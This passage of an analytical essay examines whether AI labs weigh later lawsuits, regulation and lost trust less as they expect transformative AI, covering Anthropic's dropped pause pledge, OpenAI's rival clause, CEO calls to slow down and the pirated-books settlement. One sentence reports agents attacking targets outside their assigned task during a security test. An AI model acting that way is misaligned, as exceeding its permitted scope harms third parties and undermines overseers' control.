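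Nearly all of Camping's followers chose $5 now, even over $500 later. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modestly larger sum. If money is useless after the date, choosing $5 over $500 makes sense only for someone who sees less than a 1 per cent chance that life will go on as before. The study had only a few dozen participants, but the difference between the groups was too large for ordinary impatience to explain.

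A researcher could offer lab executives a similar choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum in four years. At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, an executive who expected money to keep its value after transformative AI arrived would want about $1,500 to wait, regardless of when they expected it. An executive who expected money to become worthless would want about $3,800 if their median forecast was three years, or about $1,700 if it was 20 years.

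The results would be harder to interpret than those of the doomsday experiment. An executive who expects to be far richer in four years has less use for extra money then, and might take the $1,000 for that reason alone. The researcher would need a control group of equally wealthy executives, perhaps at software companies, who expect similar gains but have longer AI timelines. The sums would also have to be large enough for rich people to care about. Even a clear result would apply only to money, and a leader might expect money to keep its value but courts to lose power.

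### What contracts, debts and shares reveal

Without such an experiment, the next best evidence comes from deals in which a lab or its staff trade money now for money after the predicted date. Which side of such a deal someone who believes the prediction should take depends on what they expect money to be worth by then.

| Choice | A leader who expects money to lose its value | A leader who expects AI to make the lab very rich |
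|---|---|---|
| Borrow for decades | Borrows as much as lenders allow | Also borrows, to grow faster |
| Promise suppliers payments for years | Signs readily, since later payments will cost nothing | Also signs, since later income will cover them |
| Hold shares in the lab | Sells soon and spends the money | Keeps them |
| Pledge to give wealth away later | Gives up nothing | Gives up a fortune |

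Debts and supply contracts are therefore poor evidence, because both leaders would sign them. In February 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, sold bonds due in 2126. The investors who bought them presumably expect courts to enforce debts far into the future, but Alphabet would have been glad to borrow the money whether or not it expected the same. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. The payments run well past early 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its autonomous researcher. The agreement shows that Amazon expects to be paid, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expects.

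Contract terms that both sides negotiated about what happens after AGI are better evidence of what they expect. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. They also agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Neither company had reason to negotiate these terms unless it thought they could be enforced after AGI. Both companies therefore seem to have expected a carry-over (κ) well above 0, at least for commercial contracts.

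Anthropic's financial forecasts support the same conclusion. Kahn reported that the company told investors in 2025 it was on track to break even by the end of 2028. Amodei's January forecast was that AI would be as capable as all humans by January 2028, so the company was planning for ordinary profits eleven months after that. However, investors expect such forecasts from any company, and the people who prepare them may not share the chief executive's timeline.

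Whether employees sell their shares should distinguish the two kinds of believer better. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell more than $10 billion of their shares, and they sold $6.6 billion. People who thought money would soon be worthless would have sold all the shares they could and spent the proceeds. Those who kept their shares may have expected them to rise in value, which requires property rights to survive. But a cautious employee with no view about AGI would also sell some shares and keep the rest.

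Vesting rules, which set how long staff must work before they own their promised shares, are just as ambiguous. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring new staff to work six months before their first shares vested. The change would appeal to an engineer who expected AGI within two years, but also to one choosing between several employers, and labs were competing fiercely for staff at the time.

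According to Kahn, all of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. This is a large sacrifice if wealth keeps its value and no sacrifice if it doesn't, so the promise alone doesn't show which they expect. Giving the money away well before transformative AI is predicted to arrive would be a sacrifice either way, so it would be good evidence of generosity but not of what the founders think money will be worth later.

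### Why hedging makes these tests weak

A choice between $5 and $500 could reveal what Camping's followers believed because they were certain. Most lab leaders are not certain, so they will prepare for other outcomes too. For a leader with a three-year median forecast, the formula gives a 40 per cent chance that nothing will have happened after four years, so that leader should still keep a pension, renew the office lease and pay the lawyers. Ordinary planning is therefore weak evidence that a leader does not believe the forecast.

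Heavy spending is also weak evidence that a leader expects transformative AI soon. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but that it would be riskier to build for superintelligence in five years and then see it become possible in three. Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, while building late costs $2 trillion in lost business if it comes early. Building early then pays whenever the chance of early arrival is above about 9 per cent. A company may therefore spend as though superintelligence were three years away while thinking it quite unlikely to arrive that soon.

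OpenAI's use of its own agents shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents. OpenAI clearly believes that AI can speed up research, and is acting on that belief. But it gets the benefit within days, and would spend the money even if it expected AI to stop improving next year.

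The labs' deals therefore give little support to the strongest version of the hypothesis, that leaders are nearly certain of a date and expect nothing to matter after it. Leaders may still give later penalties somewhat less weight, but no contract or share sale is precise enough to reveal a difference as small as the earlier one between weights of 0.59 and 0.65, for labs that expected four fifths of a penalty to survive.

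### What leaders say about later consequences

No current lab leader appears to have said publicly that later accountability will not matter. This is weak evidence that none of them believes it, because it rests on prominent essays and interviews rather than a systematic search. A leader who held that view would also have good reason not to say so, since a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the statement to a jury.

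In some remarks, lab leaders say directly whether a consequence will still matter once AI has changed the world. In others, they only imply an answer. Many remarks are irrelevant to whether labs give less weight to later accountability, because the speaker attributes conduct to something else, such as competition.

OpenAI came closest to an explicit statement when it warned investors in its former for-profit company, OpenAI Global, to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would have after AGI. The warning implies that fines, like profits, might mean nothing by then, but it doesn't say so, and OpenAI's uncertainty about money is compatible with a κ anywhere from 0 to above 1. The same notice told investors that they could lose everything and that the company had no obligation to make a profit. Companies write such notices partly to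 protect themselves if investors later sue, so OpenAI was preparing for a future in which courts still worked. In 2025 it moved its business into a company whose investors hold ordinary shares.

Altman described a more extreme future to OpenAI's staff in October 2026. He listed three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, and in one of them a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that its rivals need, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A firm that could do that could probably ignore a court as well, so κ would probably be near 0 under that proposal. Altman's description doesn't show that he supports it, and in late November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on labs to agree limits on how intelligent their systems become, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people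 AI can get* (2026).

Clark's newsletter of March 2025 implies that he expects to answer for his conduct later. He listed three actions that he might regret if powerful AI took longer than he expected: tighter security, compulsory testing, and loud demonstrations of how people could misuse it. If the misuse never came, he would look alarmist, and policymakers might ignore later warnings. He hesitated over the demonstrations because they could damage his credibility years later, even though he thought powerful AI might arrive by 2027.

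Clark's reasoning also shows how short timelines can change how much a later loss matters without weakening accountability. He would lose credibility only if he turned out to be wrong, so the more confident he is in a short timeline, the less he should fear that loss and the more willing he should be to take precautions that slow his own company down. In the hypothesis, by contrast, a lab skips precautions because it expects to escape the consequences of harm.

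Amodei has said more about later accountability than the other leaders, and most of it is evidence against the hypothesis. In his June essay he wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in those years AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". This implies that laws passed at the usual speed could arrive too late to restrain anyone. He asked instead for rules that apply before release, which would bind a lab however soon it expects transformative AI. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block a model that failed.

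Amodei warned that AI might give someone enormous power while bypassing democratic oversight, and that companies as well as governments might use it this way. He cited the American Gilded Age and the British East India Company as cases of companies capturing or imitating the state. He therefore accepts that κ could be low, but he treats this as a danger and wants AI companies to face more checks than other private firms do. He also described public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should".

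In January, however, he had urged billionaires to support a well-designed tax on the wealth that AI creates, because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", as Kahn quoted him. This threat makes sense only if voters can still tax the rich after AI has made them richer. He therefore expects at least one political penalty to remain after transformative AI arrives, and perhaps to grow.

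These statements also serve Anthropic's interests. Kahn thought Amodei was sincere but called the January essay as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, because Anthropic sells itself to businesses as the careful lab. In September 2026, according to Curi and colleagues, New York state legislator Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Amodei's words show that he understands the case for accountability, but Anthropic's spending and conduct are better evidence of how much weight the company gives it.

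Pachocki's essay is mostly irrelevant to the question, although people could easily read it as evidence. He wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given what is at stake, yet he directs OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. Fortune reported that OpenAI wrote in the same month that it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Pachocki explains this tension by competition and by the need for powerful AI to defend against other AI. A lab could face the same pressure even if it feared lawsuits as much as any other company does. Pachocki also wants regulators or auditors to enforce common safety standards during development. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman said that month that safety, not business pressure, must set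 the pace.

According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that hasty laws are almost bound to be wrong and that wrong regulation is worse than none. This too has no bearing on whether later penalties will matter. Bad laws are worth worrying about only if companies have to obey them, and someone who expected AGI in 2060 could say the same thing.

A remark by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is a useful control because in it he openly disregards a later penalty without mentioning AI timelines. In a 2024 talk at Stanford, Schmidt imagined that the United States had banned TikTok and told students to have an AI model copy the app, along with its users and music. If the copy took off, they could "hire a whole bunch of lawyers to go clean the mess up", and if nobody used it, the stolen content wouldn't matter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students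 to steal TikTok’s IP*). Schmidt also said he was not telling them to steal music illegally, and he later had the video of the talk taken down.

His advice works even if AI never changes anything, and start-ups have reasoned this way for decades. Suppose a copied app has a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $1 billion, in which case the owners of the music sue and win $100 million. If the app fails, there is nothing worth suing for. The founder expects to gain $50 million and pay $5 million, so copying is worthwhile even if he doesn't discount the penalty for coming later. The delay also helps because the company pays only after it has become rich enough to do so.

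When a lab releases a product first and deals with the lawsuits later, it may only be following this habit. A leader's remark counts as evidence of a horizon effect only if it would make less sense coming from someone who expected transformative AI in 2060. Schmidt's remark would make as much sense from such a person. So would the main reason Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave when the company dropped a central safety pledge in February 2026, which was that its competitors were pressing ahead.

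## Safety promises made, withdrawn and renewed, 2023 to 2026

The pledge Kaplan was defending came from Anthropic's frontier safety policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards the company requires before it trains or releases stronger models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such policies, but each lab still largely decides what its own policy requires, and a lab that weakens its policy mainly risks its reputation.

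Part of that penalty comes immediately, as bad press and angry staff. The rest may come years later, when the lab asks legislators or customers to trust it and they remember the broken promise. If the hypothesis is right, we should expect labs to break promises more readily the closer they think transformative AI is, because distrust has less time to hurt them.

However, promises also become more expensive to keep as the time to act on them approaches. Suppose a lab promises to pause if its models become too dangerous. Pausing would cost it $1 billion, and breaking the promise would cost it $400 million in lost trust. While the chance of having to pause is 10 per cent, the expected cost of the promise is $100 million, so the lab keeps it. Once the chance reaches 60 per cent, the expected cost is $600 million, which is more than the lost trust would cost, so the lab drops the promise. The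 lab gives lost trust its full weight in both cases. If a lab drops a promise shortly before the date it expects transformative AI, it could therefore be discounting the lost trust, or the cost of keeping the promise could outweigh it.

The reasons that labs give help somewhat in telling these apart. The table shows whether the people who made each change since 2025 cited time pressure (AI advancing so fast that little time remains to prepare), rivals or politics.

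| Date | What happened | Time pressure | Rivals | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed two safety rules | No | No | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did without them | No | Yes | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | Lab employees asked for ways to slow AI down | Yes | Yes | No |
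| September 2026 | Four lab leaders endorsed slower development | Yes | Yes | No, but critics suspected it |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next model | Yes | No | No, but critics suspected it |

As in the leaders' essays and interviews, nobody said that later penalties would not matter.

### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) described the policy as a public commitment that would "establish clear expectations and accountability". The policy covered catastrophes such as thousands of deaths caused directly by an AI model. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

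When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advance faster than the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, addressed to the British government, makes the point more firmly. It describes the commitment to pause or delay as perhaps the policy's most notable feature, and adds that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

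The pledge had an exception from the start, which Anthropic later widened. At first Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it extended the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, many readers took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. As late as May 2025, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described it as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

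### Rules that changed just before they applied

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In the eight weeks before the release, it had narrowed two promises about ASL-3.

On 31 March Anthropic dropped a promise to work out the tests for ASL-4 before it built any ASL-3 model, because it thought the arrangement too complicated. On 14 May it narrowed the range of thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but now excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider whom a state had compromised.

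Anthropic gave a technical reason for the May change. At ASL-3, it was mainly worried that large numbers of people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model. It thought these people were more likely to find a way around the public model's safeguards than to steal the model, which few employees could do anyway. This may well be right, but Anthropic had had twenty months to notice it, and it changed the rule eight days before the rule first applied. A rule does little to restrain a lab that rewrites it when it becomes inconvenient, even if each revision is reasonable.

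Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without being sure that the model needed the stricter level. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because it accepted the burden of the new safeguards earlier than it might have done.

Dropping the promise about ASL-4 had little visible consequence for Anthropic beyond some critical coverage, including from the newsletter Obsolete. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but not in the main summary there. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had a defined process for changes, which its board must approve. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* replies that Anthropic designed that process and judges its own compliance, so a breach has no consequence for the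 company except possibly damage to its reputation.

Obsolete also came close to proposing a horizon effect when it noted that predictions of imminent AGI had coincided with an apparent rise in broken promises. Google DeepMind had published a safety report on its leading model weeks late, and the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI's testing time had shrunk from months to days. But Obsolete attributed the pattern to competition. A senior safety researcher at a leading lab had told it in February 2024 that voluntary rules work for a time, but that competitive pressure takes over once labs get close to human-level AI. On that account, labs break promises as AGI approaches because they are competing to reach it, and they may still fear later penalties as much as ever.

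### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI put its own exception in plain view. Under its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

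- rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep safeguards at a more protective level.

The reason concerned only rivals. The clause resembles a repeated-game strategy of cooperating only while the other side does. As a threat, it works only if a rival would rather keep its own safeguards than lower them and see OpenAI do the same.

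The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a second, similar model may seem to add little danger, whatever its safeguards. Williams and Freund raise this problem with Anthropic's old exception, which gave the company a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. OpenAI would likewise judge its own contribution.

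The duty to announce any adjustment is more useful because it means the damage to OpenAI's reputation would come on the day it lowers its safeguards, early enough to matter even to a lab that expects transformative AI very soon. Adding the clause seems to have required little sacrifice, since OpenAI had not yet relaxed anything.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed the pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of what Anthropic had promised became a recommendation. For instance, it had planned for security strong enough to stop other governments from stealing its most dangerous models. It now recommends this for the industry but does not promise to achieve it alone.

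Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic cannot. Neither requirement applies in a close race against less careful rivals, which is the situation Anthropic's leaders usually describe.

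Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point for Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards for future models and will raise them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Existing safeguards did not change.

Anthropic's main reason for removing the promise was that if a careful lab paused while its rivals carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It removed the promise before having to stop anything to keep it, as it had with the rule on insiders.

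In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed its danger thresholds. Quick tests could no longer show that a model lacked the knowledge to help with biological weapons, but they couldn't show that it was dangerous either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models are already available by the time such trials finish. It could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent.

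Kaplan also told TIME magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models, and that with AI advancing so quickly it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The time pressure here comes from competition, because the faster the field moves, the further a lab falls behind during a pause. That reason would apply equally to a lab that expected to face courts and voters for another fifty years.

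The change also came a month after Amodei had predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years. This timing is weak evidence that short timelines prompted the change, because he already expected rapid progress when the pledge was new. In August 2023, a month before Anthropic published it, he said in a podcast interview that a model resembling a generally well-educated person might be only two or three years away. That was a lower standard, but Anthropic's leaders did not think they had decades when they made the pledge.

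### What the withdrawal cost

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the promises were meant to make a company work hard on safeguards because falling short would be embarrassing, and he never thought they had to be unbreakable.

A lab faces embarrassment soon after it breaks a safety promise, so the prospect should restrain even a lab that ignores everything after 2028. This seems to have worked for a while. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop better filters against requests for help with weapons. But embarrassment depends on people expecting the company to keep its word, and each withdrawal lowers that expectation.

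Some people had relied on the pledge. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's essay recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to, unlike any vaguer assurances about not advancing the field. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the promises Anthropic abandoned include the one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of Mowshowitz's piece then asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

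Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but came to view it more favourably. Their main worry was that without the pledge Anthropic would be more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable but releases the model anyway will not have that effect. Other labs might also copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. However, Williams and Freund had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the addition of a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Both still depend mostly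 on the company's assessment of itself.

They objected that Anthropic's own argument should have led it to campaign harder for regulation, because if no lab can safely stop alone, the remedy is a rule requiring all of them to stop.

The lost trust does not seem to have cost the company much money. Nearly nine months later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors might have paid more had it kept the pledge, but it is at least as likely that they were glad Anthropic dropped it. If breaking a safety promise costs a lab so little money even in the short run, its leaders could choose to break it without discounting later consequences.

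### Promises to the White House

These cases all come from labs that published detailed policies, which is partly why critics noticed them. The eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 provide a broader measure. They include testing models before release, guarding them against theft and reporting publicly on their limits.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company's publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

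A zero might mean that a company had poor security or only that it had disclosed nothing about it. The study also scored companies at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether they became worse at keeping their commitments as the dates when they expected transformative AI approached. Even so, its ranking does not fit a simple version of the hypothesis, because OpenAI, whose leaders had some of the shortest timelines, outscored every company that did not expect transformative AI soon. One possible reason is that a company that gets more public attention publishes more about its safety work, and the scoring rewarded publication.

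### Employees and chief executives ask to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Clark, Pachocki and Kaplan, publicly asked for the means to go slower. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which they signed, warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

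The signatories therefore cited time pressure as a reason for restraint. They also cited competition, saying that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Kaplan had used the same argument five months earlier to defend dropping the pledge. A lab that says it cannot stop alone is at least consistent if it then asks for a way to coordinate a stop with its rivals.

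The statement did not bind its signatories, so it is weak evidence of what labs would give up. It is better evidence of what staff think, which matters because staff restrain a lab only if they object to carelessness. More than a thousand of them had now signed this warning. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

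The chief executives followed on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. An hour later Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed work.

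Amodei said he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors. He also cited a security test in July, during which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets outside their assigned task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought that proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

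Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for others. The other two proposals depended on rivals and governments. Amodei wrote that even if American companies acted together, they could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

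In an interview released the same day as his endorsement, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay may have been costly, since it disappointed investors who had hoped for a huge flotation, but it also spared OpenAI the scrutiny that comes with a daily share price.

### The charge that they wanted to head off a crackdown

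The statements appeared seven weeks before the midterm elections. Members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it hadn't chosen. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors.

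If Sacks was right, the statements are weaker evidence of concern for safety. His charge would not support the hypothesis, though, because a lab that tries to prevent a law must expect the law to hurt it. The four leaders would have been taking a political penalty seriously while saying that AI was accelerating.

But the penalty was only months away. A lab with a three-year median forecast sees an 89 per cent chance that a law six months away will take effect before transformative AI arrives. Even if the law would lose all force once transformative AI arrived, the lab would still give it 85 per cent of full weight after ordinary discounting at 10 per cent a year. A lab could therefore fear a crackdown in the winter of 2026 while not caring at all about a verdict in 2031.

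### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic met part of Sacks's challenge. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

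The delay seems to go beyond what version 3.0 of the policy required. That version calls for a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead or when every serious competitor is safer, and Amodei justified how much he was giving up by saying that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic partly paused nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Amodei had not pushed back his forecast for transformative AI in between, so expecting it soon cannot by itself explain both decisions.

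It is harder to say how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modeled how much the delay would help everyone else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research and development continues while pretraining is delayed.

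A six-week delay to one model could lose a lab customers, even if the world's most dangerous systems arrive at almost the same time as they otherwise would. Anthropic's own loss matters more for judging whether it will make sacrifices to reduce a risk, while the two or three days matter more for judging whether the public is safer.

Lifland was more impressed by a less publicised step. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger ones. The company calls this an experiment. The forecasters expect that keeping to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.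 Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which they estimate would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

Outsiders have little way of checking what a lab would have done if it hadn't announced a pause. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another noted that the six weeks would end around when a new Congress took office. A third replied that an employee would be tempted to expose such a public claim if it were false.

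A recent estimate also gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic had invited the research group METR to examine its internal data and interview staff. A few weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate covers the whole year, most of which came before Amodei called for a slower pace. Still, a lab can pause one stage of its work and be moving faster than it was before anyone asked it to slow down.

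ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the company announced the delay. Other news may have moved them, but investors evidently did not punish the company for its caution.

Amodei still rejected a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". One commenter on the post illustrated why a worried lab might slow down but refuse to stop. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 per cent chance when somebody else does, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. But any lab can supply its own figures, and if each believes itself the most careful, all of them will conclude that they should keep going, including those that are wrong about how careful they are.

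In the same essay Amodei opposed any federal law that would weaken companies' existing liability for negligence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees, although it finds Anthropic's record of making sacrifices mixed. Lawsuits are among the slowest penalties a lab faces, so a leader who defends them appears to give them some weight. But a leader who expected never to face them could defend them just as strongly, having nothing to lose by it.

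Another commenter, Afterimage, did not expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence was less than a few months away, because until then Anthropic would lose people's trust for very little gain. This is a horizon effect, similar to the one in the experiments where players cooperated for most of the game and cheated near the end. If Afterimage is right, a lab keeping a promise in 2026 is poor evidence that it would keep the same promise in the last months before it expects superintelligence.

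## Lawsuits, politics and investors: what labs risk and what they pay to protect

Anthropic suffered little measurable harm from dropping its pledge to pause. The stakes are easier to measure in court cases, election campaigns and share sales, because these leave records of what a lab stood to lose, when the loss would come and what the lab gave up to avoid it.

### Anthropic's pirated books

In January or February 2021, within weeks of Anthropic's founding, one of its co-founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. In June he took at least five million copies from another pirate site, Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic could have bought books from many places but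 stole them to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog".

According to the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), staff saw a reason to download quickly because the authorities kept shutting pirate libraries down. When the co-founder saw that the Mirror was available, he messaged his colleagues "just in time!" The court's account does not connect the downloads with AI timelines.

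Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. Its models performed worse once it stopped training them on the pirated copies. In February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project, and it then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which contractors cut up and scanned.

Three authors sued in August 2024. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on three things Anthropic had done:

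- Training models on books was fair use, because it put the books to a very different purpose and the authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their work.
- Scanning books it had bought was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one.
- Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, because Anthropic was avoiding payment for books it could have bought, and it kept many that it never used for training.

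Buying the same books later did not clear Anthropic of liability for the piracy. In July Alsup let the authors represent everyone who owned rights in the books from Library Genesis and the Mirror, provided the books met certain conditions, such as timely copyright registration. The final list had 482,460 works. The law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, so Anthropic faced between $96 million and $72 billion. It agreed to settle in August. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) announced on 5 September that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes that this is four times the usual legal minimum of $750.

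Three law firms and a member of the class have filed appeals in the case, and about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have brought their own suits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Anthropic is paying the settlement in four instalments, and the last, $450 million, is due in September 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*). That is more than six years after it downloaded the first of the books in the settlement.

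Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it was founded in the belief that AI's impact might rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could start to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade". Kaplan (2023) told the US Senate the same in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. Both statements came after Anthropic last downloaded the books, so they are recollections of what the founders believed and may not match their forecasts in 2021.

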